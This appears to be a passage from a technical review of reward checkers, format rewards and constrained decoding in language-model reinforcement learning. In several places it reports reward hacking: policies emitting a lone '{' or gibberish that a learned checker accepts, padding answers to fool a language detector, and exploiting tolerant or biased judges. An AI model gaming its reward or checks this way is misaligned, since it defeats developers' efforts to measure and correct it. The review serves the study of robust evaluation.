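Two studies from 2025 used answers that models had written. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label them, after checking that its labels agreed closely with human ones. They ran three rule-based checkers on the answers of one strong model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers, and only 78% on the hardest set. The share of right answers they accepted also fell as the answering models got stronger.

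In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models independently judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these judgments found one mistake. Wrongly rejected answers make up a smaller share of all answers. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality.

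### What false rejections do to training

A checker that rejects an answer over a stray full stop can remove a whole prompt from training. If a policy answers a prompt eight times and the checker rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. In the GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues, the rule-based checker at one point rejected every answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for language-model judges. The gap was widest early in training.

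Both groups then added a small language model as a second checker, which looks only at answers that the rules have rejected. The scores below are averages over each study's own benchmarks, in percent:

| Study | Policy before training | Rules alone | Rules and second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 60.0 |

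The gains are real but modest, and in the second row nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. The score on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while scores on the other three rose by about 0.2 points on average. Those three may understate the gain, though, because a rule-based checker also graded them and would have marked down answers that the second checker had trained the policy to give.

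The best evidence against tolerance comes from a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately corrupted checker. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer that contained a common LaTeX bracket. The models stopped using the bracket and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker, but took longer to get there. If a policy adapts to a strict checker this way, strictness slows training but does little other harm.

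That run had a single arbitrary rule, which the policy could discover by trial and error. The false rejections in *TinyV*, however, fall into 31 subcategories, and no single writing habit avoids them all. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that naturally occurring false rejections slow early learning and lower the final result. Models can also adapt in odd ways. When Egashira and colleagues rejected all answers in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repeated English words, which got its answers past the language detector.

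### When tolerant checkers accept wrong answers

Tolerant checkers also make errors. One checker that Xin tested allows a relative difference of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%, so it rejects 1,001 when the right answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Among the answers it could parse, it accepted every off-by-one error when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Some judges are looser by design. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) instructs its judging model to accept "16" for "16km" and to ignore differences that disappear when both numbers are rounded to two decimal places.

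A policy can learn to exploit a checker's tolerance for error. Egashira and colleagues let their checker accept any answer within a fixed relative error of the truth, with thresholds of 10% and 100%. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rewards were equal and learning stalled below the level of a clean run. When the checker accepted errors on only one side of the truth, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was worse, probably because it pulled the policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

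Language models used as checkers can recognize more right answers than rule-based checkers, but they also accept more wrong ones. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, the language model did worse on both counts. It rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, while the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model specifically for checking, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set, and used it as the second checker. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while the true accuracy fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Applying the rules first didn't prevent this, because they rejected the "{" and so passed it on to the model. A second checker that sees only rejected answers can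 restore lost rewards, but any mistake it makes that changes a reward is a false acceptance.

A different kind of checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, remained reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The group recommends this type wherever rules alone aren't enough. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify. Rules do nearly as well when the answers are plain numbers.

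The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while a false acceptance that the policy can reliably trigger may ruin the run. So a repair rule that changes 1% of outputs can do more harm than one that changes 30%, if the first turns wrong answers into right ones and the policy can learn to trigger it.

### Removing style before a judge or reward model scores

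The case for processing applies to open-ended answers too, where the scorer is a judge or a reward model. Here the aim is to stop the scorer from paying for looks. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five language-model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose:

| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
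|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it might be deserved. But two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A policy trained on such judges would learn to add headings and bullet points whether or not they help.

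Soumik establishes the bias and compares nine remedies, such as swapping the order of the answers or giving the judge a rubric, but does not test the obvious one of stripping the markdown from every answer before the judge reads it. Stripping also leaves some of the structure behind, because a bulleted list without its bullets is still a series of short lines. And it gives the policy no reward for using a table where the reader needs one.

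Paraphrasing goes further. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies how language affects judges, includes a prompt that tells GPT-4.1 to rewrite two answers in one common style, keep their meaning, and discard anything in the style sample that might hint at the right answer. Some indirect evidence suggests that rewriting would help. Gupta and Joshi rephrased the responses of a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That part of the gain evidently depended on wording, so a scorer given only paraphrases would not have rewarded it. The result doesn't show whether a policy trained with such a scorer would find tricks that survive paraphrasing.

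*SteerRM* (2026) leaves the text alone and works inside the reward model. It measures the bias as a score gap between a markdown version $y^{md}$ and a plain version $y^{pl}$ of the same answer:

$$\Delta(x) = f_\theta(x, y^{md}) - f_\theta(x, y^{pl})$$

It then finds internal features that respond to the formatting and suppresses them during scoring, while the reward model still receives the table formatted as a table.

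All of these methods need someone to name the superficial habit in advance, and many habits are hard to foresee. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one policy to act as a counselor and another to write stories, and both developed habits that stripping markdown would not have removed. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

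Their own remedy is to have a language model read output samples during training and write new penalties as habits appear. This raised the average counseling benchmark score over the last 50 steps from 3.39 to 3.84. They also found repeated patterns in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

### Reward models trained on cleaned text

Cleaning can introduce its own bias if it happens at one stage but not another. This could happen if a developer strips markdown from all the answers that people compare, trains a reward model on those comparisons, and then uses it to score raw outputs.

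Take a reward model with only two terms, $r(y) = q(y) + v\,m(y)$, where $q$ is a measure of quality, $m$ counts the markdown marks and $v$ is an adjustable weight. Training fits the probability that people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$:

$$\sigma\big(q(y_c) - q(y_r) + v\,[\,m(y_c) - m(y_r)\,]\big)$$

In the cleaned data both counts are zero, so $v$ drops out of every comparison and keeps whatever value it had before training. If that value is 0.2, a raw answer with ten marks scores 2 points more than the same answer without them. Since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, the reward model in effect predicts that people would prefer the marked-up version 88% of the time. The policy will learn to add marks, or to avoid them if $v$ is negative, although no comparison in the data supports either behavior.

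A real reward model is far more complicated, but the same can happen with anything that cleaning removes from all of its training text, such as broken brackets, sign-offs, or leftover tags. Running the same cleaning code before training the reward model and before using it fixes this, because $m$ is then always zero and $v$ has no effect. If the developer still wants to score raw text, the gap $\Delta(x)$ shows how much reward comes from the formatting alone.

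Rule-based checkers have a small version of this problem. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* calls it crucial to wrap the reference answer in a box before running Math-Verify, so that the same parser processes both the reference answer and the model's answer.

### Repairs that guess

The most serious objection to scoring repaired output is that a repair can make a wrong answer right. Suppose the correct total is 12, and the policy would have written `{"total": 125}` but reaches its token limit just after the 2. The repair library adds a brace, the checker reads `{"total": 12}`, and the policy earns full marks. This case is plausible, since AI SDK lists truncation among the usual causes of malformed JSON.

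Extraction can also involve guessing. When an output contains no box and no phrase like "The answer is", *Pause and Reflect* (2026) takes the last number in the text. *Entropy Regularization* does not do this because a number in the middle of the reasoning may happen to equal the reference. It says the fallback would also favour whichever model writes shorter derivations. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) also calls extraction without a clear marker risky, and accepts it only if the whole response is something like "A.".

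*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) has the model solve several problems in one output. As a last resort, its parser matches boxed answers to problems in order. The paper acknowledges that this fails if the model boxes an intermediate result. The rule recovers answers from only about 1% of outputs, so removing it would lose few answers.

Defenders reply that the software should make only changes that preserve meaning. Whether a change does so often depends on the circumstances:

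| Change | Preserves meaning if | Is a guess if |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a closing brace | the model ended the output itself and every value is complete | the token limit ended it |
| Dropping a unit | the question fixes the unit | the model may have meant another unit |
| Taking a number as the answer | it is in a box or follows "the final answer is" | it is only the last number in the text |
| Rounding | the question asks for that precision | the question asks for an exact value |
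| Filling in a missing field | the rest of the output determines the value | the software supplies a default |

The repair code should not see the reference answer, or it could choose whichever interpretation of the output matches. A developer can also test a repair step with Xin's method by feeding the step correct answers with harmless changes and near misses with harmful ones, then counting how many of each the checker accepts.

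A related objection is that the reward comes to measure the repair code. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing the extraction method alone can move a score on MATH by up to 10 points, which is more than many training methods gain. Training runs that use different repair code are therefore hard to compare. But if every repair preserves meaning, the software can't supply an answer that the model didn't have, and the gap between the repaired and raw scores is the amount lost to bad formatting. Reporting both scores for the same sample shows this loss. The survey also recommends publishing the checker's version and extraction settings, and measuring its errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

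Critics also worry that errors will vanish from the logs. If the system stores only repaired text, a policy that breaks its JSON half the time looks the same as one that never does. Storing the raw output, the repaired output and the name of each rule that fired solves this and adds little overhead. The developer can also see when a rule begins to fire more often, an early sign that the policy may be exploiting it.

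Even with logging, developers need separate audits of correctness to find wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect them. Repaired outputs are a sensible place to start the audits, since they are already marked in the log.

The last reply is to apply the repair penalty described earlier, subtracting a small amount for each repair so that clean and broken forms no longer receive the same reward. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and there are four answers: one correct and clean, one correct but repaired, and two wrong and clean. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.45. The advantages are then +0.55 for the clean correct answer, +0.35 for the repaired one, and −0.45 for each wrong one, so both correct answers stay well ahead of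 the wrong ones. The penalties for one answer must add up to less than 1, or a correct answer with many repairs would score no better than a wrong one.

The effect of the charge depends on the KL penalty. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the policy began with one clean right answer for every six malformed ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a charge of 0.2 multiplies that ratio by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so 55% of the right answers are clean at the optimum. A charge of 0.5 raises that share to 96%.

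GRPO complicates the choice because it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all four answers to a prompt are right, but two needed a repair and carry a penalty of 0.05. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, with an average of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group with two right answers and two wrong ones. Once a policy reliably answers a prompt correctly, even a tiny penalty therefore makes training discourage a stray comma as strongly as it would otherwise discourage a wrong answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, keeps the advantages at ±0.025.

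## The case for scoring exactly what the model wrote

Raw scoring removes the repair step from training. The scorer receives the exact tokens that the policy sampled, and an output that breaks the format gets zero reward or a penalty, whatever answer it contains. The main argument for raw scoring follows from the gradients worked out earlier: if the clean and malformed versions of an answer get the same reward, training does not favor the clean one. The policy can be taught to write valid output without repair only if the two rewards differ.

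Raw scoring also never credits the policy with something it did not write. In the earlier example where the token limit cut 125 down to 12, a raw scorer gives zero.

Both arguments are strongest where nobody will repair the output after deployment. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) describes a model trained to turn biomanufacturing records into JSON for regulated companies. In those records, a misformatted timestamp or an extra delimiter can cause a compliance problem or force someone to correct the record by hand. However, strict scoring also discards correct answers, as the mathematics checkers did.

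### OpenAI's rule for ending a sentence

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, penalized invalid output in some of the first preference training of language models. Their policy, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts. People picked the most positive of four continuations of the same excerpt or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive.

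The software cut each continuation at a period. For the human raters, it kept sampling until it had continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24. During reinforcement learning it did not resample, and a continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, the same rule required a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

The −1 penalty is milder than it looks, because the team had rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A continuation with a missing period therefore got the same score as one that was one standard deviation below average. If the policy could only write something worse than that, it scored higher by leaving the period out. The penalty became more serious as training raised the other scores.

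According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the policy kept sampling until it had 24 tokens, even if it produced an end-of-text token earlier. The reward model read the excerpt and the shortened continuation. The code then applied the KL penalty to each token and added the reward model's score at the last position. Hugging Face describes no step that drops the tokens after the cut, so the update and the KL penalty apparently covered all 24.

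Suppose the period is token 18. The reward model doesn't receive the last six tokens, but training assigns them the same score as the rest. Given the first 18 tokens, that score is the same whatever follows, so the updates it produces for the last six cancel on average and add only noise. Only the KL penalty affects them consistently, by keeping them near the reference model. Any drift in these tokens also counts towards the total divergence, which Ziegler and colleagues kept near 10 nats (units of divergence using natural logarithms) for the positive continuations.

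OpenAI's first system only partly scored the raw output. It checked the raw output for a period but judged the quality of a shortened copy. The policy learned to put a period in the right place, but nothing taught it to stop there.

In a later reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Hugging Face describes a version that does teach the policy to stop. The policy again writes a fixed number of tokens, but the software cuts the text at the first end-of-text token, and a summary without one scores −1. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI used this rule in 2020. The rule is nearly necessary because the reward model's training loss applies only at the end-of-text token, so a summary without that token has no meaningful score. In one sample summary, the reward model outputs 0.65 at the end-of-text token and between about −2 and −7 at most earlier tokens.

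Here too the penalty can be too small. For one Reddit post, the supervised model's complete summary scored −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7, so an unfinished summary given the −1 penalty would have outscored both. The fully trained policy's summary scored 2.9, well above the penalty.

### Rewards for format and schema

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made format rewards common. Its training rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between a fixed pair of tags. Later projects copied both rewards with small changes. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for correct tags and another 1 for a correct answer, but checks the answer only if the tags are right.

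Three studies from 2025 extend the idea to JSON. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with GRPO on 20,000 synthetic documents and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 worked examples. One reward is 1 if the tags around the reasoning and the answer are right, and 0 if not. The other compares the answer with a reference object:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{fields with the same value}}{\text{fields in either object}} + \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}\right)$$

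An answer that doesn't parse gets 0. The length term is an odd choice, because an object of the right length with every value wrong still earns 0.5. The paper also defines each output's advantage as the share of other outputs in the group with a lower reward, which is never negative, so the update never directly lowers a malformed output's probability.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 JSON schemas, which specify the fields and values that an object may contain. Their validator computes

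$$r_s(y) = \frac{\text{correct tokens}}{\text{all tokens}}$$

If the output does not parse, the validator splits it at the error, pads the break with control characters and checks the rest. PPO then uses the validator's reward together with that of a learned reward model.

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON objects, with a weighted sum of five rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{valid}} + R_{\text{keys}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{fence}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}}$$

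The first term is 1 if a strict parser accepts the output, and the second is 1 if all the required field names appear in it. The third gives up to 0.8 for a markdown code fence labelled as JSON, the fourth measures word overlap with a reference recipe, and the last subtracts a little for outputs that are too long or too short.

The results, in percent, are:

| Study | Model and measure | Untrained | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning |
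|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2 3B, outputs that pass the schema tests | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1 8B, same measure | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| Hu and Wu | Qwen3-4B, valid JSON | not reported | 72.1 | 92.1 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fields matched | not reported | not reported | 62.4 |

Agarwal and colleagues compare their model's 62.4% with 41.4% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both far larger general-purpose models. Without figures for their model before training, or after supervised training alone, the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed.

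Lu and colleagues have the best baselines, but their supervised baseline is probably weak. They turned to reinforcement learning because neither automatic generators nor prompted models could supply enough valid examples for complex schemas. On a separate test of software tool calling, reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised training for the larger model (70.1% to 52.7%) but lower for the smaller one (57.0% to 64.1%). Some of the published numbers also look wrong. Two different models have identical scores in every column of the tool test, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 85.6% on a mathematics test where GPT-4o scores 41.4%.

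Hu and Wu's "zero-shot" baseline for recipes has the same figures as GPT-3.5, so it does not show what Qwen3-4B could do before training. Their ablation is more useful than their other results. Without the reward for valid JSON, validity fell from 92.1% to 68.3%. Without the reward for field names, validity barely changed, but the share of outputs with the right structure fell from 89.7% to 45.6%. Training with PPO instead of GRPO gave 91.5% validity, so the reward matters more here than the algorithm. The studies make it likely that rewarding valid output produces more of it, but they do not reliably show how much more.

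None of the three scores strictly raw output, either. Agarwal and colleagues add the opening reasoning tag to every output before checking the tags, presumably because the prompt already contains it. Lu and colleagues have the model write its reasoning as comments inside the JSON, and the validator ignores them. Hu and Wu reward a code fence that would make a strict parser reject the output. They still report 92% validity and 85% consistency with the required format, which suggests that their software removes the fence first.

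Systems that convert scanned pages into structured data mix the two approaches more openly. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) gives zero to any output that does not parse, lacks the required top-level list, or stops at the token limit. It converts the remaining outputs to a canonical form and grades their content on a continuous scale. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) multiplies a well-formedness score by a content score, and normalizes chemical formulas before comparing them. Both systems penalize invalid output but allow different ways of writing the same content, which seems sensible.

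### When almost every sample is malformed

A strict rule works badly if the policy rarely satisfies it. Suppose 2% of samples are valid and GRPO draws groups of eight. The chance that a group contains no valid sample, and so provides no learning signal, is $0.98^8$, or about 85%.

| Valid samples | Groups with no valid answer | Groups with one | Groups with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85.1% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
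| 10% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 96.5% |

The policy can learn about content separately from form only if it has a right and a wrong answer that are both valid. At 2%, at most one group in a hundred can contain such a pair.

Raw scoring wastes many more samples than repaired scoring. Suppose half of all answers have the right content, whether or not they are valid. If software could repair every malformed answer, 99% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. Only one sample in a hundred is both valid and right, so under raw scoring about 8% of groups contain any reward. In a typical one, the single success has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven samples have −0.38 each. Three or four of those seven probably have the right content, and training makes them less likely too.

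Larger groups are an expensive remedy. It takes 149 samples per prompt for a 95% chance of at least one valid answer.

Most models do much better than 2% on ordinary JSON, but their success rates on hard formats come close to that. LLaMA-3.2 3B passed 8.4% of Lu and colleagues' tests with special characters that need escaping. If each sample had an 8.4% chance of being valid, about half of all groups of eight would contain no valid answer. In practice, failures are less evenly spread, because a policy may handle some schemas easily and never produce valid output for others.

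### Recovering a signal

The usual reply is to teach the format first. Supervised training on a modest number of valid examples can move the policy out of the top row of the table. Hu and Wu's supervised model produced valid answers 72% of the time, and at that rate fewer than one in 20,000 groups of eight would have no valid answer. Hugging Face trained its summarization policy this way first, on supervised data in which every example ended with the end-of-text token. Hugging Face warns against also using that token for padding, because training code ignores padding and the model would never learn to stop.

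A warm-up needs valid examples, and Lu and colleagues could not get enough of them, so they used partial credit. If four outputs all fail to parse, with 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their tokens correct, a pass-or-fail reward gives each an advantage of zero. With partial credit, comparing each output's reward with the average of the other three gives advantages of about +0.40, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.40.

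In a short test with the 3-billion-parameter model, pass-or-fail training raised the share of valid outputs from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the graded validator raised it to 35.6%. Writing comments about the structure helped far more, raising it to 44.9% even with the pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit also weakens the original argument for raw scoring, because it makes the first of the four outputs more likely even though no strict parser would accept it.

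*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives partial credit for field names. The credit is the number of names that appear in both the output and the schema, divided by the number that appear in either. If the schema has `items` and `total` and the output has `items` and `sum`, the credit is one third. A language-model judge, instructed to ignore formatting, grades the content separately.

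Separate rewards of this kind let a malformed answer still teach something about content. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, train two models to judge which of two answers people prefer. A correct choice earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and invalid output costs 1.5. If the software can still recover the choice from an invalid output, it scores that choice as well. Assuming that the two amounts simply add up, the rewards are:

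| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | +1 | −1 |
| Invalid output | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The right choice always earns 2 more than the wrong one, and valid output always earns 1.5 more than invalid output. Recovering the choice is a form of extraction, so this scheme is another hybrid.

Zou and colleagues also subtract a running average of past rewards instead of the current group's average. Suppose every output in a group is invalid, contains no recoverable choice and earns −1.5. Subtracting the group's average would give each output an advantage of zero. With a past average of −0.5, each gets an advantage of −1, so the policy still learns to avoid them. However, the policy does not learn what to write instead. The paper also doesn't test this rule on its own.

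### When the format reward works against the task

A large penalty for bad format can outweigh the reward for good content. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) subtracts 2 points for a broken format, while its reward for complying with the instructions is at most 0.5. Under GRPO, a group of eight answers might contain three right answers that earn 1, three valid but wrong answers that earn 0, and two malformed answers that earn −2. The average is −0.125, so the valid but wrong answers get a slightly positive advantage of +0.11. If the malformed answers earned 0 instead, that advantage would be −0.77.

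*CLGRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem in small models that process images and text. Their format reward fluctuated throughout training and never reached 100%, so training focused on well-formed answers because of their format. *CLGRPO* trains the format in a separate stage.

A format reward can also discourage the policy from taking actions that risk a format error. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting more frames. A badly written request breaks the format and earns nothing. Suppose an immediate guess is always well formed and is right 25% of the time, while requesting frames breaks the format 40% of the time and otherwise leads to the right answer 60% of the time. With 1 point each for format and correctness, guessing earns 1.25 on average and requesting frames earns 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. Without the format reward, guessing earns 0.25 and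 requesting frames earns 0.36, so requesting frames is the better choice. *FrameThinker* dropped the format reward after finding that its model learned to guess.

It could do this because an invalid request ends the attempt and forfeits the reward for a correct answer. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons in several rounds and summarizes each one for the next. The paper likewise calls a format reward largely redundant, because the next round can't start if the software can't find the summary.

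*MEM1* (2025), which trains agents to keep a compact memory during long tasks, tested a penalty of −1 for wrong tags. Training converged faster with the penalty, but the final model's exact-match score on a set of two-part questions was 0.466, against 0.709 without it. The penalized model also wrote less, which the paper interprets as a sign that it had explored fewer ways of reasoning.

*SSRL* (2025), by contrast, trained a model to search its own knowledge instead of the web, and found that a format reward improved results on every benchmark. Without it, responses grew drastically longer. This may be because the model supplies its own search results, so bad formatting doesn't interrupt anything and the task reward alone does little to enforce a structure.

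The choice of format rule also affects training. *PrAg-PO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, often got its best results by adding simple format rewards to the reward for correctness. It also tried a stricter rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer, to stop the model from rambling, but that rule could make training collapse early.

### Telling better formatting from better answers

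Policies tend to learn the format first. In Hu and Wu's run, the validity reward rose quickly over the first 100 steps, and the content reward rose more slowly until step 250. They suggest the validity reward dominates the early updates because it has the heavier weight, but they did not measure the size of the updates. Format may also be easier to learn, since one rule covers every prompt while the content differs for each.

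This order makes the training curve misleading. Under raw scoring, accuracy is the share of outputs that are valid times the share of valid outputs that are right. Suppose half of the valid outputs are right throughout training, while the share of outputs that are valid rises from 60% to 98%. Measured accuracy climbs from 30% to 49%, although the model is no better at the task.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and tested it on the harder MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points under strict scoring but only 3 under lenient scoring, so about three quarters of the apparent gain came from formatting. The paper also found that most of the model's internal features whose activity rose with the reward responded to paragraph breaks, markdown and the markers between reasoning steps.

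Those were short training runs, and longer ones might show more growth in ability. But the same doubt applies to any study that reports only strict scores. After training on schemas, Lu and colleagues saw small gains on mathematics and science questions, which they attributed to fewer parsing errors. In their main results for the smaller model, the MATH-500 score rose from 35.4% to 43.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.4% to 58.0%.

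Reporting both the raw and the lenient score, as suggested earlier, separates the two effects. The lenient score requires the extraction and repair code that raw scoring keeps out of training. But as long as that code is used only for evaluation, not to compute the reward, training does not reward the policy for exploiting the code's mistakes.

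## The case for restricting generation to valid outputs

Scoring raw outputs wastes samples when the policy rarely writes valid ones. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing valid outputs with invalid ones gives a weak signal when most samples are invalid. Repairing outputs before scoring doesn't reward the policy for writing valid output itself. Constrained decoding avoids both problems by blocking every token that would break the format. Each sample is then valid as written, so the scorer can receive exactly what the policy produced, and the whole reward can depend on content.

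The gain can be large. In the earlier example, only 2% of samples were valid, so most groups of eight contained no valid answer. Constraining generation makes all eight valid, so nearly every group could contain both right and wrong answers, as with perfect repair. This assumes that forcing the format does not make the content worse, which is the main point in dispute.

### From a grammar to a mask

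A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid. One rule for JSON might state that a list consists of an opening bracket, numbers separated by commas, and a closing bracket. Software can also translate a schema into such rules. Generation then repeats five steps for every token:

1. An incremental parser follows the text so far and records its position in the grammar, called the parser state. After `[1, 2, 3`, the state is "inside a list, after a number".
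2. From this state, the software works out which tokens leave the text completable. Here they include another digit, a comma and a closing bracket.
3. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
5. The sampler draws a token, and the parser updates its state.

Constrained decoding blocks the end-of-text token until the text is complete. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not provide.

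Grammars and language models divide text differently, which complicates the second step. A grammar works with symbols such as brackets, numbers and operator names. One of the model's tokens may contain several of these, such as a quotation mark, a brace and a comma, while a long name may take several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the operator `bvand`, which a model may begin with the tokens `b` and `v`. The parser cannot advance until the name is complete, so a second component, the lexer, tracks the unfinished name and which names could still complete it. After `bv`, only `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor` remain possible.

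Checking every token at every step would be slow, so most systems do part of the work in advance. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses the vocabulary and the grammar's basic symbols together and skips combinations of symbols that no token could produce. Among the best-known systems, Outlines handles regular expressions and grammars, SynCode handles general programming-language grammars, and DOMINO handles tokens that don't line up with the grammar's symbols. XGrammar combines precomputation with other optimizations and runs inside vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models.

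The mask guarantees that the text so far can be completed, but the model may reach its token limit first. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) had the small model Gemma-2-2B write TOML configuration files. It ran out of tokens in 8.9% of attempts with a complete grammar and in none without the grammar. A developer who constrains generation therefore still needs a rule for scoring unfinished outputs.

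### Why masking distorts the output

Let $M_t$ be the set of tokens allowed at step $t$, and let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the unrestricted model gives to token $v$ at that step. The masked policy, $\tilde\pi_\theta$, replaces this probability with

$$\tilde p_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)}{Z_t} \;\text{ for } v \in M_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in M_t} p_t(u)$$

and with zero for all other tokens. $Z_t$ is the *valid mass*, the total probability that the unrestricted model gives to the allowed tokens.

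One might expect the masked policy to produce each valid text in proportion to how often the model writes it. That distribution, the model's own conditioned on validity, is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{valid}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \text{ valid}} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)} \;\text{ for valid } y$$

The two generally differ, as an extended version of the JSON example shows. The policy again writes the right numbers, 1, 2 and 3, with probability 0.7. It then writes a closing bracket with probability 1/7 or a comma with probability 6/7. After the comma, it closes the list 99% of the time, which makes the JSON invalid, and adds a 4 the other 1% of the time. With probability 0.3, it instead writes the wrong list, `[1, 2, 4]`.

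As in the opening case, the grammar allows the comma after the 3 but then blocks the bracket. Only the 4 is left, and rescaling raises its probability from 1% to 100%.

| List | Unrestricted | Conditioned on validity | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]`, right | 10% | 24.6% | 10% |
| `[1, 2, 4]`, wrong | 30% | 73.9% | 30% |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, wrong | 0.6% | 1.5% | 60% |
| `[1, 2, 3,]`, malformed | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |

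A list that the policy would write 0.6% of the time now makes up 60% of the samples. If the developer had left generation unrestricted and repaired the comma afterwards, about 69% of the lists would have been correct.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the same effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time. They imposed a grammar that accepts only `00000` and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allows only `00000`. With this constraint, only 30% of its strings ended in 1.

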